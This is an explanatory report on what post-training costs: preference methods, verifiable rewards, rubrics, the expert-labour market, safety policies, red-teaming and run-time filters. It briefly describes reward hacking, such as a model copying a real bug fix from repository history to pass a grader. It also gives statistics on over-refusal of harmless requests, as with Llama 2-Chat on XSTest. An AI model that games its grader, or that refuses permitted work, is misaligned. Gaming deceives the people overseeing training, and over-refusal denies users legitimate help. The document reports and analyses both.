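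In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same labelled data. Across five datasets, PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO. It was 2.9 points better in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points worse in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more. With the same number of comparisons, switching from Anthropic's HH data to UltraFeedback improved the DPO model by 3.2 points.

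A year later, the best PPO model that Malik and colleagues trained beat the comparable DPO version of Tülu 3, but PPO training with most of their good reward models only matched it. PPO's advantage seems real but small, and a team needs a suitable reward model and well-chosen settings to get it.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains in theory when DPO or RL should perform better. With unlimited data and models flexible enough to represent the ideal solution, both reach the same result. If the reward model is too limited to represent people's preferences but the assistant can still represent the best behaviour, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't rely on a separate reward model. If only the assistant is too limited, RL has the advantage because an accurate reward model can guide it to the best behaviour it is capable of.

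When data is limited, a separate reward model can also need fewer comparisons than DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d possible features affect the true score. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model designed to look for a few important features can reduce the error to about (k log d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these are 1,000/n and 69/n, ignoring constants. Real preferences are unlikely to fit this assumption so neatly, so the factor of 14 doesn't predict the difference in practice. But the result shows that when human comparisons are expensive and the preference is simple to describe, DPO could add more to labeling costs than it saves in computing.

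For a small team that already has a set of comparisons, DPO is the sensible place to start. A separate reward model makes more sense when the team has many unlabelled prompts whose answers no program can check, or plans to use the scores for other purposes.

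## Automatic checks, rubrics and the market for expert work

A team doesn't need a reward model when a program can check whether an answer is right. Since late 2024, developers have trained assistants heavily on such tasks. They have also extended the idea to professional work by having experts write down what a good answer must contain. The cost is then in creating each task and a way to grade it, typically $200 to $2,000 per task, and much of the money goes to lawyers, doctors and engineers paid by the hour.

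### A sum, a program and a piece of legal advice

Suppose a user asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A verifier extracts the final number from the answer, compares it with 77 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. A reward model could score the same answer, but it would only predict what annotators prefer, so it might give a neatly written wrong answer a higher score than a clumsy correct one.

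If the user asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, many different programs would be correct, so the verifier runs the function on inputs with known results instead of matching it to a single answer. Lambert, who uses both of these examples, tests it on 0, 1 and 10. A program that only stored those three results would also pass, so the verifier's accuracy depends on its tests.

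Suppose a tenant asks what to do about a landlord who has kept the deposit. No program can check the advice, and two good answers may differ a lot. A reward model would give an answer one score without a reason. A rubric lists what the answer should contain, such as the legal deadline for returning a deposit, and a person or a model checks the answer against each point. Someone who knows the law has to write the rubric.

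### RL with verifiable rewards

Lambert and colleagues introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. They had first planned to call it "RL with ground truth rewards", but changed the name because a checking function also works where many answers are correct. Earlier researchers had also rewarded correct answers, often only to improve mathematics, while the Tülu 3 team made this a stage in training a general assistant.

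The training maximises the average of

v(x, y) − β · KL

where v is 10 if answer y to prompt x is correct and 0 otherwise. This is the usual RL objective, KL penalty included, with a verifier in place of the reward model.

The team used 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematics questions that already had answers, taken from the training sets of two public benchmarks. For the other half, the team took existing instructions and added constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Each type of constraint needed only one checking function, so a small amount of programming produced almost 15,000 tasks.

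For the 405-billion-parameter version, this stage raised the score for competition mathematics from 59.9 to 67.3 and the score for following precise instructions from 85.0 to 86.0. In smaller trials, performance improved on each skill trained, but the average across all tests didn't always rise. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's made the results noisier. Average scores often fell when the KL penalty was weak, so over-optimisation can occur even with a verifier.

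With this method, nearly all the labour goes into writing the tasks and their tests. Unlike a human comparison, a verifier can mark any answer from any version of the model at almost no extra cost. In some of their trials, Lambert and colleagues went through the same arithmetic questions about 13 times, and Lambert reports that training can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over a few problems. Public mathematics sets supply tasks and tests for free, but a developer who wants an assistant to handle expense reports has to commission them.

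### Tasks and simulated environments

An RL environment is the software in which a model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task combines the environment with an instruction and a grader, which may be a verifier or a model applying a rubric. In a copy of Airbnb's website, for example, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and the grader would check its choice.

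Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers about this market in early 2026. SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* gives a price for simple copies of websites and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on Chinese data companies, gives prices for records of people at work, which developers also train on.

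| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Faithful copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Record of a user's actions | ¥1,000–3,000 ($150–440) | 硅星人Pro |
| Full record of a piece of work | About ¥10,000 ($1,470) | 硅星人Pro |

The dollar figures for China assume 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The fixed cost of an environment is spread across its tasks. A $300,000 copy of Slack used for 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each, while a $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100. Exclusive rights raise the price fourfold to fivefold, so two buyers can pay very different amounts for the same work.

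Quality control is expensive. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model told to fix a bug might look through the repository's later history and copy the real fix. One founder said checking a grader against such tricks takes "many many iterations". Managers also have to make sure contractors aren't passing off a language model's work as their own.

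Tasks also need to be the right difficulty, because common RL algorithms compare several attempts at the same task and learn nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. A model that solves a task 2% of the time still has a 27% chance of failing 64 attempts in a row. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Like preference data, tasks therefore become less useful as models improve. andersonbcdefg argues in *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup* that a task's value falls towards zero once models have the skill it teaches, because they can then produce cheap training data for that skill themselves.

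Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, make the case for paying more. They assume that an attempt uses 500,000 tokens, that a model makes 64 attempts per run, and that a developer uses each task in five runs. At $15 per million tokens, the computing comes to

500,000 × 64 × 5 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $2,400 per task

They argue that it makes little sense to spend that much on computing for a $100 task that teaches the model little. They work for Mechanize, which builds RL tasks, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their estimate also uses the retail price of xAI's Grok 4, which they defend as the revenue a developer gives up by not selling the computing. A developer with spare capacity gives up less. If the true cost were a fifth as much, the total would be $480. In August 2025 they predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task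 within about a year. Most prices reported in the later interviews were lower.

Their basic point is still sound. With 320 attempts, a $1,000 task costs about $3 per marked attempt, compared with perhaps $5 for a human comparison of two answers. The task is good value only if the grader is reliable, because a faulty grader will mark all 320 attempts by the wrong standard.

### Rubrics as rewards

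Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a reward for RL. Each criterion j has a weight w_j, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets it (c_j = 1) or not (c_j = 0). The reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

A verifier is the special case with a single criterion that a program checks. The team weighted criteria at 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional and 0.9 if they concerned a common mistake. An invented rubric for the tenant's question might look like this:

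| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct deadline for returning the deposit | 1.0 |
| Advises asking for a written list of deductions | 0.7 |
| Mentions the small-claims court | 0.3 |
| Avoids promising that the tenant will win | 0.9 |

An answer that meets every criterion except the one about the court scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. One that gets only the deadline wrong still scores 0.66, although the mistake could lose the tenant the case. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights hard to tune. They got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall grade. This also took only 16 judgements per prompt, one for each sampled answer, whereas marking each of the 7 to 20 criteria separately would take 112 to 320.

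They tested several ways of training Qwen 2.5 7B on about 3,500 medical prompts. The scores are for 1,000 other prompts from HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians:

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall grade | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
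| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did about as well as the human ones, but only when the model had a reference answer. A developer can therefore save on writing rubrics but still needs a person or a stronger model to supply good answers. Much of the gain over a plain grade also came from the reference answer, and rubrics added about four points more. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from fitting that judge's scoring.

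In a related experiment, using one generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics specific to each prompt. Every new prompt therefore needs its own rubric, which limits the savings from scale. But rubrics helped small judge models most, so a team with good rubrics can use a cheaper judge.

Developers also use rubrics where a verifier is available. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics even when the final answer is right. Experts often write the criteria for open-ended professional work. 硅星人Pro reports that some tasks have 40 or 50 criteria, and a few have more than 100.

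### The price of an expert's hour

In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for lawyers, up to $120 for software engineers and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. These are advertised rates, mostly upper limits, so they are a poor guide to average pay.

Mercor, founded in 2023, is one of the largest firms selling this work. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts its gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91% of it from AI model developers. Mercor has told potential investors that its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The $614 million was 70% more than its gross revenue for all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. The Chinese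 summary by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, misreports the 70% as year-on-year growth.

According to the same summary, Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a customer pays about $1.50 for every dollar a contractor receives. The remaining third covers Mercor's own costs and any profit. If a lawyer at $400 an hour spent two hours on a task and its rubric, the customer would pay about $1,200. For a software engineer at $120 an hour, the customer would pay $360. Both figures, which exclude any checking or software, fall within the usual range for a task.

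Mercor has kept growing. Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' finances, puts Mercor's gross revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its network has more than five million experts, according to its chief executive in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), but far fewer are working at any one time.

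The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $1.5 billion a year, or two thirds of about $2.2 billion, which fits the annual revenue rate of $2 billion that 茄子 gives for June. The average is only about $133 per contractor per day, or 20 minutes' pay at the top rate for lawyers, so most contractors must work short hours, earn much less than the advertised maximum, or both.

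The Star describes this expert work as gig work in which professionals are paid to help make their own jobs, and their colleagues', obsolete. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 硅星人Pro that experts do it to pay tuition fees or earn extra income, though this is the employer's view of their motives. According to andersonbcdefg, the crowdworkers of 2023 were "useful for now, disposable later", and the people now building environments are in the same position. Contractors and customers also have to trust Mercor with their data. A security breach at the company in March 2026 exposed four terabytes, after which it faced a class action and Meta suspended their work together.

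### Does human data cost more than computing?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that data labelling in 2024 cost 3.1 times as much as the computing for leading models. They added up the revenues of labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and compared the total with the reported computing costs of six models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

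The revenue total includes every customer and project, whether or not the data reached a released model, while the computing total covers only the final runs of six models. Zhu and Kang state this limit in a footnote, so the ratio may be correct as they define it, but it doesn't show that developers spend more on human data than on computing.

Figures from the buyers suggest the opposite. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on acquiring training data that year. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on research computing at about $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The data would cost about 3% of the 2026 figure, or 5% of the 2025 one. Anthropic's share may be larger. It discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year, and the research group Epoch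 AI estimates from press reports that it spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they went public. Epoch AI divides their 2025 spending as follows:

| Developer | Research computing | Serving users | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, nine months | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million | $86 million |
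| Z.ai, six months | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million | $48 million |

Data bought from outside firms should fall under "other". Even if that whole category were data, it would equal 61% of spending on research computing at MiniMax and 26% at Z.ai. The category leaves out data work by the developers' own employees, which counts as staff costs. 硅星人Pro describes researchers at Chinese laboratories labelling data while they wait for processors.

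Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, and attribute this largely to Mercor. That can't plausibly be the growth of the whole market, because Mercor was too small to account for it. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, while Sacra puts Mercor's at an annual rate of $34.6 million at the end of that year. The 88-fold figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, in which a tiny company can count as much as a large one.

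Their two case studies depend on an assumed price of $100 per item. For MiniMax-M1, 140,000 items at that price would cost $14 million, or 28 times the $500,000 spent on computing for RL. For SkyRL-SQL, a model trained to write database queries, 600 items would cost $60,000, or 167 times the $360 spent on computing. Both totals are replacement costs, like Kandpal and Raffel's for pretraining text, and nobody is known to have paid either amount.

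MiniMax-M1's data and computing would cost the same if each item of data cost $3.57. At $200 an item, the bottom of the range for commissioned tasks, the data would cost 56 times as much as the computing. Zhu and Kang point out that data would still cost more than computing at $10 an item. But a team that reuses public questions with known answers, as Tülu 3's developers did, pays almost nothing per item.

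The case studies therefore support the narrower claim that, for a small RL run on an existing base model, paying people to create every task could easily cost more than the computing. They provide little evidence about the total budget of a frontier developer, which also pays for pretraining and far more experiments.

### Ability and aligned behaviour

Most spending on tasks and environments seems to go towards making models more capable. Lambert describes RLVR as focused on performance rather than behaviour, and the main areas of demand are coding and office work. Foody says AI laboratories want models that do "economically valuable work". 硅星人Pro reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked through professions roughly in order of economic value.

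Some of the same money also buys aligned behaviour. Half of Tülu 3's verifiable prompts trained the model to follow users' instructions exactly, which is part of alignment in the ordinary sense. Work on graders that a model can't cheat serves both purposes, because RL reinforces whatever earns a high score, including cheating. Money spent on preference data about harmful requests, or on rubric criteria about honesty or caution, more clearly goes towards behaviour.

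Company accounts don't show spending on safety or human data separately. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that about $19 billion of the total went on research and development, but gives no separate amount for either. Epoch AI's categories for other developers also don't separate them.

The invented rubric for the tenant shows why the split is hard to make. Three of its criteria test legal knowledge, and the one about not promising a win tests honesty. A lawyer would write all four in one sitting and charge one hourly rate. The developer could label each criterion by purpose and divide the bill, but training doesn't require those labels, only the total score.

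## Safety policies: from written rules to trained behaviour

A safety policy records decisions about what an assistant should do with sensitive requests. Someone has to make these decisions before an expert can write criteria for the answers. Developers and researchers have published costs for several later steps, including red-teaming and filtering, but almost never for writing the policy.

### What a safety policy is

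A safety policy governs how the assistant responds, whereas laws bind people and companies. A law on medicines may forbid unlicensed people to prescribe, but it probably won't determine whether a chatbot should repeat the maximum dose printed on a packet.

A company's usage terms can forbid customers to use its product for fraud, and the company can close the accounts of those who do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates the company's usage policies, which cover what people may do with its products, from the Model Spec, which covers how its models should behave.

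A list of banned words is a crude way to enforce a policy. A filter that blocks "overdose" would stop a parent from asking what to do about a child's overdose, and would miss a dangerous question that avoided the word. Applying a policy well requires judging meaning and context, which takes a trained person or a capable model.

### Three forms of policy

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises its five values in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*: be faithful to human intent, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, facilitate human agency and act with care. He considers the current version similar in practice to the previous one.

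The core of the document is a ranking of instructions by authority. Root-level rules come first, followed by instructions at the system, developer and user levels, and then guidelines. No user or developer can override a hard rule, such as the one against helping to build a bomb. Most other rules are defaults that users or developers can change. Short examples pair a good response with a bad one. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the good response provides the plan while the bad one raises ethical objections first.

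Anthropic published the current form of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) relies less on ranked rules and more on explaining the character and judgement the model should have. A few hard constraints remain, including a ban on helping with biological weapons. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses.

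A hazard taxonomy lists kinds of harmful content, with a test for each. The industry consortium MLCommons uses 12 hazard categories in its AILuminate benchmark. Its assessment standard describes the kinds of user who might write a hazardous prompt and defines when a response counts as "violating". Meta's Llama Guard, a family of models that classify prompts and answers, uses a similar list.

| Form | Main content | Most direct use | Main weakness |
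|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | Ranked rules and paired examples | Graders and tests | The examples may avoid the hard cases |
| Claude's constitution | Priorities, reasons and a few absolute limits | Synthetic data and rankings | Careful readers may apply it differently |
| Hazard taxonomy | Categories and tests for a violation | Labels for a filter | A useless refusal can pass |

Mowshowitz, who makes the criticism in the first row, complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that several rules would support, so they teach little about difficult cases. Good borderline examples take more expert time because people have to argue about them.

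A policy's length also affects computing costs. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, says the constitution is over 35,000 tokens long. If a judge model read all of it before each of 100,000 labels, it would process 3.5 billion tokens. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that would cost $3,500, excluding the answers being judged. Storing the processed text for reuse, or giving the judge only the relevant passage, would cut this considerably. A taxonomy of a page or two would add little to the cost.

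### From rule to guideline

A user might ask, "How much paracetamol can I take in a day, and what happens if I take more?" Most people who ask this probably have a headache or a fever. A few may be thinking of harming themselves, and the wording alone doesn't show who they are.

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes the Model Spec of February 2025 as a five-level chain of command. By default, the Spec required the assistant to give information without giving regulated advice. In notes on medical assistants, phosseini summarises OpenAI's example of a user who feels dizzy. The assistant should mention possible causes, such as dehydration or low blood pressure, and suggest seeing a professional, but it should not make a diagnosis. By the same reasoning, it could repeat the dose limit on a paracetamol packet but shouldn't set a dose for someone with liver disease.

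Claude's constitution covers nearly the same case. It allows Claude to give more latitude to a user asking about maximum doses when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, while bearing in mind that people sometimes pose as doctors. A taxonomy could class the question as specialised advice or as suicide and self-harm, depending on the rest of the conversation.

None of these is precise enough for an annotator comparing two answers. A team would need a guideline that says, for example, that a good answer gives the packet limit, warns that other products may contain the same drug, and explains that too much can damage the liver before the person feels ill. If the user has already taken too much, the answer should begin by telling them to get urgent help. If the user seems distressed, it should respond to the distress and leave out amounts. It shouldn't lecture.

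Each of those instructions needs a clinician's approval and a trial with annotators. Omissions in them can be expensive. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI annotators who, when comparing answers to self-harm requests, preferred those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline. A model trained on those preferences would give the same number to people in other countries. Correcting such a fault can mean relabelling the data, which would cost $50,000 for 10,000 comparisons at $5 each. A clinician might have spotted the gap in an hour, at a far lower cost.

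### Example answers and open safety data

The team then needs answers that follow the guideline, paired with answers that break it in instructive ways. If a clinician charged $150 an hour and took 20 minutes over each pair, 100 pairs would cost $5,000. The hourly rate and the time per pair are assumptions, since developers rarely publish what they pay for this work.

For more general safety data, a team can download two sets that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and their collaborators released in 2024. WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* by Jiang, Rao and colleagues, has about 262,000 prompts with answers. Roughly half of the prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones, so that a model learns to answer these and refuse the others. WildGuardMix, from *WildGuard* by Han, Rao and colleagues, has about 92,000 examples, labelled by whether the prompt is harmful, whether the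 answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Most of the text in both sets is model-generated, and people labelled WildGuardMix's test portion.

These two sets supplied 100,000 of the 110,983 safety examples used to train Tülu 3. If those examples were of average length, their share of the final SFT run cost about $45 for the 8-billion-parameter model and $760 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The computing for ordinary safety training therefore costs very little for a team that uses open data.

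Neither set was written to fit a particular team's policy. The downloaded response to the paracetamol question might be a refusal, or an answer that doesn't mention the liver. The team has to find the examples that conflict with its rules and remove or rewrite them.

### Graders built from the rules

Mu and colleagues responded to the problem of costly relabelling by building a grader from the policy. They divided the rules into short propositions that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains an apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability φ that each one is true. The reward is then

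R = R_help + w₁φ₁ + … + w_kφ_k

where R_help comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and the weights w reflect what the policy wants for that kind of request.

For the paracetamol question, suppose the proposition that the answer gives the packet limit has a weight of 1, and the proposition that it lectures the user has a weight of −0.8. A long, preachy answer might have a helpfulness score of 2.0 and a probability of 0.9 on both propositions, for a total of 2.18. A plainer answer with a helpfulness score of 1.6, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, gets 2.42. The preachy answer has the higher helpfulness score, but the plainer one ranks first once the grader's weighted probabilities are added.

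The researchers labelled about 500 answers by hand to tune the grader's prompts, and they report that fitting the weights takes only minutes on a laptop. At $5 a label, that would be $2,500 of annotation. They compared the resulting assistant with one trained on human safety labels:

| Safety signal | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 100% | 85% |
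| Rule-based rewards | 97% | 97% |

The combined score (the harmonic mean of the two columns) was 91.7 for human labels and 97.1 for rule-based rewards. The rule-based method, which is also cheaper, scored higher because it produced far fewer wrongful refusals, although it let through some disallowed content. That tradeoff is clearly worth making for rude jokes but may not be for instructions on making a weapon, and the people who write the policy have to choose. The method also works better for rules that reduce to simple propositions than for matters of taste.

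Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) used no human-written answers in *Deliberative Alignment*, the method OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models. A model receives a prompt with the relevant part of the safety policy and writes out how the policy applies before it answers. A judge model, also given the policy, selects the best results. The developers then delete the policy text from the prompts and run SFT on the selected examples, so that the new model learns to recall the rules and reason from them without having them in the prompt. In a later round of RL, the judge scores new answers.

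The resulting o1 model resisted attempts to get round its rules better than GPT-4o did, and refused fewer harmless requests. The policy step doesn't account for all of that difference, because o1 was a reasoning model and other parts of its training differed too. Extra computing also offsets part of the saving on labels, since the model has to write its reasoning every time someone uses it. OpenAI describes the technique as helpful but not a complete solution, because a model can learn the right outputs for the wrong reasons and then behave badly in new situations.

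AI feedback, which is also used in training with the constitution, reduces the need for human labels in the same way. All of these methods make the policy text more important, because a model now reads it thousands of times without an annotator to notice when a rule makes no sense.

### The price of red-teaming

Written rules and ordinary training data miss many faults. Red-teamers look for them by trying to make the model misbehave, and the developer uses what they find to improve the policy, the training data and the filters.

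The usual reference price for red teaming comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). For this project, Anthropic paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 attempts, and *Human or Synthetic?* based its price for human labels on that figure. About 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80% of the attempts. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and those on Upwork earned $20 an hour. The $60,000 excludes the researchers' time, the computing and the interface.

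The payments also covered attempts that led to no confirmed fault, and reviewers often disagreed about whether an attempt had succeeded. If one attempt in 20 exposed a new fault, each new fault would cost about $30 before any review. As a model improves, a smaller share of attempts exposes new faults, so the cost per fault rises even if workers' pay stays the same.

Specialist work is harder to price. Meta used more than 350 people to red-team Llama 2, including employees, contractors and outside experts in subjects such as cybersecurity and election fraud, but *Llama 2* does not report the cost. At $1,000 per person, an illustrative figure, the total would be more than $350,000.

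Some developers pay testers for success instead of time. When Anthropic invited the public to test a filtered version of Claude in February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and the company paid $55,000 to four of them. That averages about $15 an hour, but the other 335 people received nothing. A well-known company can get skilled labour cheaply this way, but a small team offering the same prize for an obscure model probably couldn't.

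### Filters at run time

Training makes bad answers less likely but can't rule them out, so many developers add a separate model that checks prompts, answers or both while the assistant is in use. For the paracetamol question, this filter might check whether the conversation suggests self-harm. The filter adds to the cost of every request, including harmless ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models generated training examples from the list for two classifiers. One checked the prompts and the other checked Claude's answers as it wrote them. In tests with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

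*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper design. A small probe reads the assistant's own internal activations, which exist anyway, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier that sees the prompt and answer together. If the probe costs c₁ per request, the larger classifier c₂, and the probe passes on a fraction f of requests, the average cost is

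c₁ + f · c₂

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that running a classifier on every request would add 40% to the total cost. Running it on only 2% of requests would add 0.8%, plus the small cost of the probe.

| Anthropic's filter | Extra computing | Effect on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2025 | 23.7% | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Later version, 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% of requests refused |

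For a service that spends $10 million a year on computing, the overhead would fall from $2.37 million to about $100,000. These filters cover a narrow set of extreme dangers, so the figures don't show what enforcing a whole policy would cost.

Filtering may add a higher percentage to a small team's bill. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard is small beside a 400-billion-parameter assistant but as large as an 8-billion-parameter one. Models process text faster than they generate it, so the filter wouldn't double the bill, but it could easily add more than the 1% that Anthropic reports. A probe like Anthropic's needs access to the model's activations, which a team has with an open-weight model but not with a closed one rented through an API.

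### Wrongful refusals

A policy that refuses harmless requests also has indirect costs. The person with a headache gets no answer, the developer has still paid for the computing, and some customers leave. Refusing a medical question can also harm the user, for instance someone who has taken too many tablets and needs to know that it is urgent.

Llama 2-Chat became the standard example of a model that refuses safe requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts for *XSTest* that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%, while GPT-4 answered nearly all of them.

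In Meta's own tests, Llama 2 trained with all of its safety data wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts and 27% of a set of 210 borderline ones. A refusal rate therefore means little without a description of the prompts, since a developer can report a low rate by testing on plainly harmless requests. Meta also found that wrongful refusals became more common as it added safety data, which is one reason later datasets include so many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

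The 0.05% for Anthropic's later filter is a more recent measurement, on real traffic. It counts only the requests the filter blocks, not those Claude itself refuses. Even at this rate, the filter would block 500 of every million requests. If ten of the million were dangerous and the filter caught nine, 491 of the 500 blocked requests, or 98%, would be harmless. That percentage would be even higher if dangerous requests were rarer.

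The harm done by each kind of error also depends on the subject. Refusing 491 people who asked about nerve agents may be justified if it stops nine attacks, but refusing as many who asked about paracetamol to avoid nine slightly careless answers would be absurd. A single threshold for all subjects is simpler to run, but it will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

### Revision

Policies change while the model is in use. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The October 2026 version brings the total to five in less than 14 months.

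Several of these updates would affect the answer about paracetamol. The September 2025 update replaced the earlier refusal style with "safe completion", in which the assistant gives whatever help it safely can. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) now treats refusal and safe completion as alternatives for certain harmful requests, so an old training example that rewarded a flat refusal may be wrong. The October 2025 update extended the self-harm guidance to signs of delusion and mania. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) then added principles for users aged 13 to 17, so the best reply to a 15-year-old may differ from the best reply to an adult.

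OpenAI does not publish the cost of any of these changes. The cost of a revision depends largely on how the team applied the old rule. If it used a grader built from propositions, the team edits a few lines, checks them against a few hundred hand-labelled answers and trains again. A team that used human preference labels may have to buy the comparisons again.

The rules can also describe behaviour that the model doesn't yet show. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and lists several reasons why released models don't fully match it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI published in March 2026 to track the gap.

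### Why nobody prices the policy

Policy work mostly doesn't generate invoices the way annotation and computing do. At OpenAI, dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, and many more in research, engineering, product, legal and other departments have commented on it. Anyone in the company can propose a change. Much of the writing restates existing policy work in simpler and more consistent language, so even a careful record of the hours spent on the document would leave out the hours spent on that earlier work.

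If 40 people each spent 5% of their time on the policy, and each cost the company $400,000 a year, the annual cost would be $800,000, more than 13 times Anthropic's minimum bill for red-teaming in 2022. All three inputs are invented, and halving two of them would reduce the total to $200,000.

The work of outside experts is a little better documented. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reports that more than 170 clinicians helped it with mental health conversations by writing ideal responses, rating the model's answers and advising on the approach, but it doesn't give their hours or fees. The clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors had agreed on ordinary answers. Someone therefore still has to decide which view becomes the rule when experts disagree.

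The difficulty of separating out the cost of safety policies is enough to explain most of why developers don't publish it. The same meeting may settle a rule, a product feature and a legal risk, and nobody needs to divide its cost among them to release the model. Developers may also withhold the figure because a low one would look negligent and a high one would invite questions about what the money bought.

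### Borrowing a policy

A small team can legally copy either of the two best-known policies. Anthropic released Claude's constitution under a Creative Commons CC0 licence, which lets anyone use it for any purpose without asking permission. OpenAI released the Model Spec under the same licence in February 2025 (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*).

OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", and leaves out training recipes and many internal distinctions. It also keeps its annotator guidelines, labelled borderline cases and graders private. A team that copies the Spec doesn't have to write general principles, but still has to do most of the work in the paracetamol example.

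Some of the content won't fit either. The Spec includes commitments about ChatGPT and assumes a company with usage policies, monitoring and other safeguards around the model. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that some of Anthropic's own specialised models don't fully fit it. A hospital in another country would have to change the rules on medicines, emergency numbers and professional advice, and have somebody qualified approve the changes.

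Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on such adaptation. They classify model specs, give advice on writing and applying one, and list eight open problems.

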